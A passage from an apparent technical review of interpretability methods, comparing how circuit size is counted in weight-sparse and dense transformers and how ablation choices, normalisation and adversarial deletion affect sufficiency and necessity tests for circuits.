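In at least one case, sparser connections between nodes explain the entire reduction. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied vision transformers, which classify images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained dense model, then trained it further to recover some of the lost accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang learned masks much like those of Gao and colleagues to find a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class.

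At 70% sparsity, the pruned models' circuits had about 3 times fewer weights than the dense model's, and at 90% they had about 9 times fewer. However, they had slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes on average, and those of the four main pruned models contained between 15.6% and 15.9%. Only 30 to 35 of the 100 classes had a circuit with fewer nodes after pruning.

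The drop in weights is almost exactly what deleting weights everywhere would produce. If a circuit keeps its nodes while the model loses 70% of its weights, the circuit should have 3.3 times fewer weights (1/0.3), and at 90% it should have 10 times fewer. The measured reductions are a little smaller because the pruned circuits contained a slightly larger share of the remaining weights, about 24% to 25% compared with 23% in the dense model.

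To make the node counts comparable, Zhang trimmed every model's circuit for a class to the same level of agreement with its full model, since circuits that imitate their model less closely can be smaller. Zhang also prevented the normalisation steps from amplifying the few nodes left after deletion. Without that restriction, pruned circuits could look smaller than dense ones.

The 16-fold ratio may not be an artefact of the same kind, because Zhang removed weights from a computation that had developed during dense training, whereas Gao and colleagues' models had to learn under the sparsity limit. Zhang suggests that training can organise the computation around sparsity but pruning afterwards can't, and proposes testing this by training the same vision model with sparse weights from scratch. Zhang's sparsest models also keep 1 weight in 10, compared with about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest language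 models. Still, Zhang's result shows that a large drop in edges isn't evidence of fewer nodes, even when it is measured with a careful version of the same method.

### A replication counted in nodes

Drori's 2026 replication, done in the Anthropic Fellows Program, comes closer to answering the question for language models because he measured circuit size in nodes. He wrote his own version of the pruning algorithm from the published description, with small differences, and trained models on SimpleStories, a dataset of short stories in simple English, instead of Python code.

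He compared circuit sizes on the pronoun, two-name and question-mark tasks described earlier. The pronoun task uses the five most common male and five most common female names in the dataset. The two-name task is a simplified version of indirect object identification, a standard test in circuit research. In that test, a sentence mentions two people and the model must identify which one the last word refers to.

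On the pronoun and two-name tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

This is the best available evidence that sparse training reduces the number of nodes as well as the number of edges. Having fewer edges per node can't produce this result by itself, since a node counts once however many edges it has. The result also comes from different data and tasks, and from separately written pruning code. However, he replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average. Using zero usually gave much smaller circuits, so his node counts don't directly fill the gap in Gao and colleagues' comparison.

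One possible reason for the weaker result on question marks is that the task depends on several cues. It uses real sentences from the dataset, where the evidence for a question can be a word like "why" or the order of "do" and "you". The first two tasks use fixed templates in which a name determines the answer. If sparse models have less of an advantage when a task depends on several cues, the method would be less promising for harder behaviours, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

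Drori's filter may also have favoured the dense model, since he kept only sentences that it got right, whether or not the sparse models did. A sparse model that performed poorly on some of these sentences would need more nodes to reach the same average loss, or might not reach it at all. Selecting sentences that every model in the comparison gets right would remove this problem.

### Twelve nodes and twelve neurons

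Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit has 12 nodes. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports circuits with a median of 12 neurons, but the two counts are almost unrelated.

The Sparse Transformer is a five-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. It has dense weights but sparse activations, since only the 8 most active of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer keep their values on a given token. Korznikov and colleagues look for a separate circuit for each prompt, such as "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", where the next word is "eat". They add neurons to the circuit, with all other MLP neurons set to zero, until the right word gets at least 95% of the probability that the full model gives it. With a limit of 50 neurons per circuit, they reach this level on 15 of 16 prompts, using between 3 and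 49 neurons.

These circuits leave out attention, which keeps running in full, and they don't count residual channels as nodes. The string-closing circuit has only two MLP neurons, so its size would be 2 by this method. Counting weights instead makes the Sparse Transformer's circuits look very large. Each neuron has one weight for reading from each of the model's 256 residual channels and another for writing to it, so 12 neurons have 12 × 512 = 6,144 weights.

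A circuit for a single prompt also has to meet a weaker requirement. In Gao and colleagues' tasks, the same nodes must be able to produce either answer, whereas a circuit for the prompt about Jack only has to make "eat" likely. It would meet that requirement even if it also predicted "eat" for a prompt in which Jack was thirsty. Korznikov and colleagues have some evidence that their circuit's prediction depends on hunger, since forcing a neuron that responds to hunger to a strongly negative value sharply lowered the probability of "eat".

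The architecture also limits the size of these circuits. At most 40 MLP neurons are active on any one token, so on a short prompt the search starts with at most a few hundred candidates.

Korznikov and colleagues also don't report how many neurons a dense model would need, so their results don't show whether the circuits are smaller than they would be in a dense model. They instead compare how easily individual neurons can be described in sparse and dense models. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from examples and then used it to guess which new examples would activate the neuron. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the Sparse Transformer, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence that activation sparsity makes neurons easier to describe, and the second dense model helps to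 separate the effect of sparsity from that of width.

The studies also differ in what they put in place of deleted nodes and in when they stop pruning:

| Study | Unit of size | What one circuit covers | Value of deleted nodes | Required performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | edges, for the main result | all prompts in a task | average | a fixed task loss, usually 0.15 |
| Drori | nodes | all prompts in a task | zero | a given task loss |
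| Zhang | share of all nodes | all images, for one class | average | equal agreement with each full model |
| Korznikov and colleagues | MLP neurons | one prompt | zero | 95% of the full model's probability |

Any of these differences can greatly change circuit size. In Drori's pronoun task, for example, circuits had about 10 nodes when deleted activations were set to zero and about 100 when they were set to their average. The required performance varies even within a study. On Korznikov and colleagues' prompts, the full model's probabilities ranged from about 0.82 to 0.999, so the 95% rule corresponds to losses from 0.05 to 0.26. That range includes the loss of 0.15 that Gao and colleagues required.

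Gao and colleagues compare their circuits with those from earlier studies, which were built from features found after training and which they describe as having thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. The difference is probably too large to come only from how nodes and edges were counted, but the nodes, tasks and models all differed, so a ratio between the two sets of numbers would mean very little. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which rewrites the weights of trained dense models in a sparse form, avoids part of this problem by comparing methods at matched fidelity.

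Within a single model, a circuit's size depends on which parts of the model it may include. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict the next step of a mathematical proof and extracted three kinds of circuit. The most compact kind could include only MLP neurons and the output channels of attention. The other two could also include queries, keys, values and the channels that each block reads and writes. Sheng and Fu report size as a fraction of the nodes a circuit may include, so the denominator also depends on the kind of circuit.

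Comparisons that keep the definition fixed appear more stable. Sheng and Fu grouped models by their earlier training and ranked the groups by circuit size. The ranking for compact circuits stayed the same when they repeated the extraction, and the rankings for the other two kinds of circuit stayed the same whether they counted a query and its key as one node or two.

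## Testing sufficiency: what replaces the deleted parts

Circuit size depends on how researchers define a node and on what value they replace it with when they delete it. They need a replacement because later blocks of the transformer still read the channels that the deleted node wrote to. Researchers have used several replacement values, and the same circuit can pass the sufficiency test with one and fail it with another.

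### The test as a formula

Let *C* be the set of kept nodes. When the pruned model runs on a prompt,

value of node *i* = whatever it computes from its inputs, if *i* is in *C*

value of node *i* = *rᵢ*, if *i* is not in *C*

where *rᵢ* is the replacement value. The circuit is sufficient at the usual target if the resulting task loss, *L*(*C*), is at most 0.15.

Kept nodes compute as usual, but sometimes on altered inputs. If a kept neuron reads a channel that three deleted nodes write to, it receives their replacement values, so its activation can differ between the pruned and full models on the same prompt. The formula does not measure this difference because it includes only the final answer.

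### What each replacement leaves in the model

Suppose a node's activation is 5 + *q* + *v*. The term *q* is +1 if the prompt opened a string with a double quote and −1 if it used a single quote. The term *v* is +2 or −2, depending on a variable name that both prompts in a pair share. If *q* = +1 and *v* = +2, the activation is 8.

| Replacement | Value on this prompt | What later nodes can still get from it |
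|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | nothing, not even the constant |
| Mean ablation | 5 | the constant |
| Resample ablation | 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on the prompt drawn | the constant and the usual spread of values, but nothing about this prompt |
| Activation patching from the paired prompt | 6 | the constant, the variable name and the opposite quote type |

Some papers don't distinguish between the last two rows. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses "resample ablation" and "activation patching" interchangeably, although a randomly drawn prompt and a carefully matched one preserve very different information.

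Mean ablation also depends on which data the average comes from. Suppose a node is 1 inside strings and 0 elsewhere, and a tenth of the tokens in the pretraining data are inside strings. In the quotation task, the model always makes its prediction inside a string. Averaging over those positions would set the deleted node to 1, so the circuit would still have the information that the position is inside a string. The average over the pretraining data is 0.1, so pruning has to keep the node if the circuit needs that information.

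Gao and colleagues replace deleted parts with their pretraining average. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* uses the average over the task's own training prompts, which is less demanding because circuits can then leave out whatever stays the same throughout the task.

### Why patching misses the variable's name

The variable-type task, `set_or_string`, shows how much a replacement can hide. The two prompts in a pair share a variable name and differ only in whether it refers to a set or a string.

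The circuit for the easier version of the task leads Gao and colleagues to believe that the model recalls the variable's type in two steps. An attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name into the token that contains `set()` or `""`. A head in layer 6 then uses the name at the end of the prompt to find that token and copies the type from it.

Suppose the search deletes the channel that holds the copied name. Activation patching takes the replacement from the other prompt in the pair, where the variable has the same name. The layer 6 head still finds the right token, the loss doesn't change, and the search leaves the channel out. The finished circuit then includes the nodes that carry the type but not the ones that let the model find it. Mean ablation replaces the copied name with an average over the pretraining data, which makes the match fail or at least weakens it, so the search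 is more likely to keep the channel.

Resampling from a random prompt in the task would usually bring in a different name, so it would also expose the missing step. But in the easier version the name is always `current`, so every prompt in the task would supply the right name, and only a replacement from outside the task removes it.

In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with activation patching, but the circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. Patching is a reasonable way to find which nodes distinguish two particular prompts, but a poor test of whether a circuit can do the whole task.

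### Scores that change with the method

Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for the best-studied circuit in a language model, the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification. On a prompt like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". The score is the percentage of the full model's lead that the circuit recovers:

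score = 100 × (circuit's lead) / (full model's lead)

where the lead is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions.

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Replacing the deleted parts with values from other prompts instead of the mean lowered the faithfulness score, and so did deleting nodes at every token position. Deleting edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean.

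The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3.5 and 0.5. Averaging the leads first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 87.5% and 500%, which average to 294%. The second percentage is so large because the full model's lead on that prompt is tiny. On the real circuit, scores for a few individual prompts were in the tens of thousands of percent.

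A tiny transformer with a known algorithm provides evidence that the correct circuit, as well as its score, can depend on the ablation method. The model was compiled by a program rather than trained, and it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the correct circuit has to include the edge, but resample ablation preserves it, so the correct circuit can omit the edge.

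Earlier researchers had judged three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered the whole circuit. When Miller and colleagues compared against the resampling circuit instead, and had all three algorithms delete edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation method.

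Later work has started to address this. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* repeats one of its GPT-2 evaluations with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, with the ranking of units unchanged. This is a useful check on the scores of units already chosen, but it can't show whether a search that used zero ablation from the start would have chosen different ones.

### Causal scrubbing

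*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) proposed a stricter test. The researcher diagrams an explanation of which parts of the model compute which features, then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that a swap is harmless. If the explanation is right, the loss should stay about the same.

The explanation has to meet two conditions. If two values of a node mean the same thing under the explanation, they must be interchangeable. This condition matters most when someone reads a circuit by hand. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with its value on any other input must not hurt the model's performance.

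When people say a node "doesn't matter", they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. Removing such a node can still impair the network, because later nodes may have adapted to its value being around 5, for example, even if nothing depends on the exact value. Resampling keeps the node's values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current prompt.

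In the earlier three-node network, which computes 2*A* − *B*, the false circuit passes under mean ablation but fails under resampling. It deletes *A*, the first string's quote type, and reverses *B*, the second's. Resampling sets *A* to +1 or −1 at random. When the right answer is "double", *B* is −1 and the output is 2*A* + 1, which is +3 half the time and −1, the wrong sign, the other half. The circuit therefore gets half its answers wrong. If the circuit keeps *A* and resamples *B* instead, every answer is right.

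Few explanations do well on the full test. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On the scale they used, 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and a more specific explanation that combined them recovered 72%. A simple explanation of how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences recovered 35%, and adding further pathways raised this to 86%.

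Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Their models meet the interchangeability condition on some tasks but not on others. In early results, they found that the condition on irrelevant nodes, even by itself, was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They say some variant of causal scrubbing will ultimately be necessary for full confidence in the circuits.

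Resampling is harder to pass than mean ablation. Suppose there are two possible answers, the circuit gives the right one a lead of 2 logits, and a deleted node changes that lead by +3 or −3 with equal probability. Under mean ablation, the lead stays at 2 and the loss is 0.13, which meets the target. Under resampling, the lead is either 5 or −1, and the average loss is 0.66. The loss rises faster as the lead falls, so random variation around the same average lead can only raise the average loss, at least when the deleted node adds directly to the logits.

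The extra loss should count against the circuit if the full model gets these prompts right even though one node shifts its answer by 3 logits in either direction. Those shifts must either help or be offset by another node, and in both cases the circuit leaves out something that the full model relies on.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a false explanation. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it may overrate an explanation that ignores nodes that suppress an answer. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that few people had built on the method. He suspected this was partly because it is moderately annoying to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they are.

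### The case for mean ablation

Chan and colleagues had three objections to mean ablation, and Gao and colleagues reply to each of them.

One objection to mean ablation is that it gives the model combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. Gao and colleagues answer that this matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes it leaves out. But some dependence is almost unavoidable, because the remaining nodes still read channels that contain the replacement values, and the normalisation step before each block divides every channel by a quantity that depends on all of them.

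They add that even when the circuit does depend on deleted nodes, unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. This is plausible for a deletion chosen at random, but the search chooses deletions to minimise task loss. Suppose only 1 deletion in 1,000 helps by accident. Among the 65,536 read and write masks, about 65 deletions would then help, and the optimiser would find and keep many of them. The search also runs 256 times with different settings. The average effect of a deletion is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of the deletions the search keeps.

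Another objection is that mean ablation affects measured performance unpredictably. The reply is that it probably makes scores noisier and worse on average, but is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. This reply has the same weakness, because noise makes the result look better if one reports only the best of many attempts.

The remaining objection is that freezing a node removes variation that the model may need. Suppose a model has a backup node that becomes active only when the main node is inactive. Fixing the main node at a low average could activate the backup, and the search might then return a circuit that contains only the backup. Gao and colleagues also delete the circuit from the full model to check that performance collapses, which they say reduces this risk without eliminating it. The check would expose the error in this example, because the main node would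 still perform the task without the backup and performance would not collapse.

Mean ablation over the pretraining data is a reasonable choice, and clearly better than patching between paired prompts. But the argument that this test is conservative is only convincing for circuits that someone proposed before running it, and is much weaker for circuits that an optimiser selected for passing it.

### Why zero ablation gives smaller circuits

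In his replication, Drori got smaller circuits with zero ablation than with mean ablation in all but one of the comparisons he plotted. On the pronoun task, the circuits had roughly 10 nodes with zero ablation and roughly 100 with mean ablation. He wanted smaller circuits at a given loss, so he used zero ablation for the rest of the project.

He doubts this decision in his conclusion, where he writes that mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, although 100 nodes is far more than he had hoped for on such a simple task. Changing only the replacement value makes a tenfold difference in the number of nodes. That is large compared with the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models, even though the latter is measured in edges. Researchers who choose the ablation method that gives the smallest circuits are partly optimising the test.

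Drori's result may still fit the idea that unusual activations mostly hurt, because zero may not be unusual for a single node in these models. Gao and colleagues let only about a quarter of the activations at each location be nonzero, and Drori copied their training method closely. A typical node would then be at zero most of the time and might hardly ever be at its average. If zero were the more extreme value, the search should have needed more nodes to repair the damage.

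Normal use never puts almost every node at zero at once. This state could help explain the small circuits, because it leaves the residual channels much emptier than usual, which affects the normalisation steps.

### When normalisation magnifies a weak signal

Before each block, and again before the final logits, the model rescales its residual channels. If the *n* channels have values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the normalisation step in Gao and colleagues' models divides each of them by the root mean square:

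RMS = √((*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²) / *n*)

If deletion makes most channels smaller, the RMS falls and the remaining channels come out larger.

A hypothetical model has 100 channels just before the last normalisation. Ten carry the answer, each with a value of 0.5. The other 90 are unrelated to the task, and each has a size of 1. The right answer's lead is the sum of the ten answer channels after normalisation. The circuit keeps one answer channel. Deletion sets the other nine to their average of 0 and reduces the 90 unrelated channels to a size of 0.1.

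| Model | RMS | Lead of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.96 | 5.2 | 0.01 |
| Circuit with one answer channel | 0.11 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Same circuit, divided by the full model's RMS | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The circuit has a tenth of the full model's signal, but its loss is nearly the same because the normalisation step multiplies that signal by about nine. If that step divides by the full model's RMS instead, the circuit needs four answer channels to get its loss below 0.15.

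Drori found that something like this happens in real models. The residual vector after the last layer was smaller in the pruned model, so the final normalisation magnified it more. He then ran the full model on each batch, saved the scale from every normalisation step and used those scales in the pruned model. Freezing the scales led to much larger circuits at the same loss. He thinks freezing them is the right way to prune, though it had mixed effects on prompts the search had not seen.

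Freezing the scales helps the circuit a little, because they come from the full model's run on the same prompt. But each scale is only one number per token at each step, so it probably carries little information about the answer.

The replacement value affects how far the vector shrinks. A node's average squared activation equals its squared mean plus its variance. For the node with activation 5 + *q* + *v*, this is 25 + 5 = 30 if the two kinds of quote and the two names are equally common. Zero ablation leaves 0 of the 30, mean ablation leaves 25, and resampling leaves all 30 on average. The effect should therefore be strongest with zero ablation, but it is also a concern with mean ablation, which removes nearly all of the squared activation of nodes that average close to zero.

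Freezing the normalisation scales might make less difference in Gao and colleagues' own procedure, because they fit a scale to the final logits after pruning, and that scale can supply the missing confidence. Preventing small circuits from gaining confidence from either source would require freezing the normalisation and dropping the fitted scale.

### When two deleted nodes cancel

A circuit can also pass because the deleted nodes' contributions happen to cancel. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2. Outside it, node *P* adds 4 to that lead on every prompt, and node *M* subtracts 4. Each of the two possible answers is right on half the prompts, so each node's contribution towards a given answer averages zero.

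| Deleted | Lead of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 + 4 − 4 = 2 | 0.13 |
| *P* and *M* | 2 | 0.13 |
| *P* only | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2.13 |
| *M* only | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.002 |

The ordinary sufficiency test compares only the top two rows, and by that measure the circuit is perfect. But *P* and *M* each affect the answer twice as much as the whole circuit does. If *M* is inactive on some other kind of prompt, *P* will dominate the full model's answer, and a researcher who has studied only the circuit won't know that *P* exists.

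With a pair like this, the circuit at least matches the full model's output on the task. But when there are thousands of candidates, the optimiser can leave out a group of important nodes whose effects combine to lower the loss.

Resampling doesn't necessarily help. Under Redwood Research's default rule, all the irrelevant nodes that feed into the same node take their values from one random input. *P* and *M* would then come from the same prompt and still cancel. If each comes from its own prompt, they cancel only half the time, the lead is −6 in a quarter of cases, and the average loss rises to 1.56.

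Sampling every node separately makes the result depend on how finely the researcher divides the model into nodes, which is why Redwood Research ties the samples together. It also breaks normal relationships between activations that a faithful circuit might need.

### Deleting random or adversarial subsets

A more direct way to find cancelling nodes is to delete only some of the nodes outside the circuit. If they are all irrelevant, deleting any subset of them should be harmless. In a formula, the requirement changes from *L*(*C*) ≤ 0.15 to

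*L*(*S*) ≤ 0.15 for every set *S* that contains *C*

This idea comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a trained model's weight matrices into sums of simple components. Only a few components should matter on any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls a decomposition mechanistically faithful if every subset of components that includes the important ones is sufficient to compute the model's output.

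Nobody can check every subset, since 100 deleted nodes already have about 10^30 subsets. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) samples them at random, including partial deletions. The 2026 method uses an adversary, which is an optimiser that searches for the deletions that increase the loss most. In the example with *P* and *M*, the average loss over the four possible deletions is 0.60, and the adversary would choose the one with a loss of 2.13. Either loss is high enough to reject the circuit.

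An adversary has a bigger advantage over random deletion when many small effects cancel. Suppose 50 of the deleted nodes each add 0.4 to the lead and another 50 each subtract 0.4, so their total effect is zero. Deleting only a random half of these 100 nodes usually moves the lead by about 2, while deleting only the 50 positive ones moves it by 20.

The adversary can also exploit the normalisation effect. In the example with 100 channels, it could delete the nine missing answer channels but leave the 90 unrelated ones at full size. Normalisation would then barely magnify the circuit's signal, and the circuit's loss would be 0.46.

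Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on a dense four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which nodes affected the output. They think this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, including those that look for the largest set of nodes they can delete without changing the output. Pruning for the smallest circuit is a similar approach. But the evidence comes from components of a dense model, so it's unclear how much larger the circuits of weight-sparse models would become under the same test.

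Deleting subsets doesn't replace resampling, because the two catch different mistakes:

| Treatment of the nodes outside the circuit | Circuit that uses the wrong string | Circuit that omits *P* and *M* |
|---|---|---|
| all fixed at their averages | passes | passes |
| all take values from one random prompt | fails | passes |
| each takes a value from its own random prompt | fails | fails |
| random or adversarial subsets fixed at their averages | passes | fails |

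The wrong-string circuit omits only node *A*, and the answer on the task prompts is right whether *A* is active, partly active or fixed at zero, so no choice of subset can expose the problem.

The choice of score also matters. If a circuit only needs a low task loss, adding *P* fixes the circuit that omits *P* and *M*. The lead is then 6 without *M* and 2 with it, and both leads give a low enough loss. But the new circuit still omits *M*, which lowers the full model's lead by 4 logits. Bushnaq and colleagues instead require the model's output to stay the same, which a change in the lead from 2 to 6 would violate.

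Finally, an adversary can break a faithful circuit. Suppose the 100 small contributions are noise, each randomly positive or negative on each prompt. They don't represent any mechanism, so the circuit should omit them. But an adversary that can choose a new subset for every prompt can delete the 50 or so that are positive and lower the lead by about 20.

Making the adversary choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of prompts limits this. With 128 prompts, most of the noise averages out, and the same adversary could lower the average lead by only about 1.4. It would still find *P* and *M*, because they behave the same way on every prompt. A drop of 1.4 would still make a circuit with a lead of 2 miss the target of 0.15, so the batch has to be large compared with the number of nodes the adversary can delete.

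## Testing necessity: removing the circuit and keeping the rest

Besides running each circuit alone, Gao and colleagues deleted it and left the rest of the model running, a test they call inverse pruning. The model does very badly without the circuit. This is good evidence that the circuit matters, but deleting other kinds of nodes could have had the same effect.

### The inverse test

Gao and colleagues reverse the sufficiency test by setting the circuit's nodes to their pretraining averages and letting all the others compute as usual. They then measure the task loss. They give no numbers in the text, but report that deleting the circuit severely impairs performance and that the damage grows slightly as the circuits get larger and more accurate. If the damage grows only slightly, most of it must come from nodes already in the small circuits.

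A model that has lost only the information separating the two answers has a loss of about 0.69, and one that spreads its probability evenly over all 2,048 tokens has a loss of 7.6. A loss far above 0.69 therefore means that the model is confidently wrong on some prompts or has stopped predicting either answer. In the second case, the deletion has destroyed more than the model's ability to tell the two answers apart.

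The inverse test has two advantages over the sufficiency test. First, the search optimised the circuits for sufficiency, not necessity, so the result is less likely to come from picking the best of many attempts. Second, the test deletes only a small fraction of the nodes, so the rest of the model stays much closer to its normal state than when nearly everything is frozen, and normalisation is less likely to magnify a weak signal.

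If performance collapses when the circuit is removed, the rest of the model has no complete backup that works without retraining. But parts of the circuit may still be wrong. Different routes to the answer often share their last few steps, so a circuit with the right final steps but the wrong early ones will usually pass this test, as the false circuit in the three-node network did.

### Deleting something else instead

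Gao and colleagues don't describe a control that would help show how much of the damage is due to the choice of nodes. They don't compare deleting the circuit with deleting an equal number of random or highly active nodes, and they don't report how much deleting the circuit harms other tasks.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does include a random control, though for dense models. The method repeatedly cuts the least important connections for one behaviour and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs through the connections that remain. Senthil Kumar applied it to eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, then removed either the finished circuit or the same number of random edges. The median accuracies were:

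| Behaviour | Intact model | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Completing a Python docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Removing random edges has almost no effect on three of the behaviours, so nearly all the damage from removing the circuit depends on which edges are removed. On agreement, random removal lowers accuracy by 0.12 and circuit removal lowers it by 0.52. Without the random-removal control, a reader would have attributed the whole 0.52 drop to the circuit.

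The zeros are probably partly due to the replacement value. Senthil Kumar replaces the value on a removed edge with its value on a paired prompt that has a different right answer. Suppose the circuit adds 4 to the right answer's lead and the rest of the model adds 1. Mean ablation removes the 4 and leaves a lead of 1, so the model still gets every prompt right. Replacement from the paired prompt turns the +4 into −4 and leaves a lead of −3, so the model gets every prompt wrong. This makes the circuit look indispensable even though the rest of the model can do the task, if less confidently. Gao and colleagues' mean ablation suits a necessity test better because it removes the circuit's information without supplying the opposite information.

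Random nodes would also be too weak a control for a weight-sparse model. Many of its neurons never activate, and most of the others are at zero on a typical token. Removing a dozen nodes chosen at random from more than 65,000 would probably change nothing, so almost any circuit would look important by comparison. A fairer control would be nodes with about as much activity and as many connections as those in the circuit.

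Senthil Kumar ran one control of this kind, for sufficiency, replacing each attention head that feeds the circuit's final output with another head from the same layer. Median accuracy fell by 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance. Adding a random edge had no effect, so the drop in accuracy came from losing the original heads.

### When two parts can each do the job

A real part of the mechanism can fail the inverse test if another part does the same job. Suppose attention heads *A* and *B* both find the opening quotation mark, and each adds 3 to the right answer's lead.

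| Heads running | Lead of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | 6 | 0.002 |
| *A* only | 3 | 0.05 |
| *B* only | 3 | 0.05 |
| neither | 0 | 0.69 |

One head is enough to meet the target loss of 0.15, and each node adds to the penalty, so pruning tends to keep one head and drop the other. If it keeps *A*, the circuit is sufficient. But *B* still runs when *A* is deleted from the full model, and the loss is 0.05, so the circuit isn't necessary. A circuit with both heads is necessary but not minimal. When a model has backups, searching for the smallest circuit therefore tends to find one that isn't necessary.

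Real models have backups like this. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads that mostly take over when those three are deleted. Senthil Kumar's smaller circuit keeps all three main heads but drops three of the backups, perhaps because a ranking computed on the intact model gives little weight to heads that are needed only after the main ones are deleted.

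Gao and colleagues found partial redundancy in their circuit for nested lists. The attention blocks in layers 2 and 3 both write to the residual channel that holds the list's depth. Setting layer 3's write to zero raises the pretraining loss by 0.004 nats per token. Replacing that write with a linear function of layer 2's write raises the loss by only 0.0007, so layer 3 mostly repeats and amplifies what layer 2 writes. For simplicity, they removed layer 3 from the circuit by hand and scaled up layer 2's write to compensate.

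The cleaned circuit therefore omits a node that the full model uses. It would probably pass the inverse test anyway, because it includes the layer 4 head that reads the depth, and deleting that head cuts off both nodes that write the depth. The paper describes the test only for circuits as pruning found them, so it's unclear whether the test was repeated after the clean-up.

Whole-circuit results also reveal little about individual edges. Senthil Kumar switched off the edges one at a time and counted those whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. The median share of such edges was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the behaviour, although it was 100% in circuits with eight edges or fewer. The median was zero in circuits of matched accuracy from the unmodified models.

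Very small circuits allow a stronger check: testing every subset. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits with at most 13 edges and found that 11 had no smaller subset that worked. One of the others had 12 edges when 3 were enough. The same check would be easy to run on Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit, which has 12 nodes and therefore only 4,096 subsets. It would show which of the 12 nodes the circuit needs, though a smaller circuit could still exist elsewhere in the model.

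### When every task needs the node

The inverse test can also make a node look important to a task when it only matters to the model's general functioning. For example, a node *H* might offset large swings in another channel and so keep the normalisation steps working properly. Fixing *H* at its average removes the offset on every prompt. The losses below are hypothetical.

| Deleted node | Loss on closing strings | Loss on closing lists |
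|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| the node that carries the quote type | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| *H* | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The second column shows that the damage from removing *H* is unrelated to strings, although the first column alone makes *H* seem far more important to closing strings than the node that carries the quote type. Any circuit that contains *H* will pass the inverse test, whatever its other nodes are.

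Deleting each task's circuit in turn and measuring the loss on all 20 tasks would test whether the circuits are specific. If they are, each deletion should mainly raise the loss on its own task, with some effect on tasks that share a mechanism, such as the two versions of the variable-type task. The released models and circuits should make this experiment fairly easy to run, and it would probably be the most useful addition to the necessity result.

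Until then, there is only indirect evidence about how specific these circuits are. The two neurons and two attention components at the centre of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Deleting these components also cuts the other 32 edges, which may serve other behaviours or do very little. Gao and colleagues also say that concepts in their circuits are often spread over nodes that serve other functions too, especially on more complex tasks, though much less than in dense models.

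The paper also reports that setting the string-closing head's query channel to zero raises the pretraining loss by 0.000147 nats per token. This increase is tiny, so the channel can't be doing much for the model in general, which is some evidence that it is specific to closing strings. But the damage to closing strings may be small too. If 1 token in 1,000 closes a string of this kind, and all the damage falls on those tokens, the loss on each rises by about 0.15 nats, well below the 0.69 nats that losing the quote type would add. One possible reason is that a head with a zero query still attends evenly to every token and may copy some information about the quote type that way. Breaking down the loss by token would show where the damage falls.

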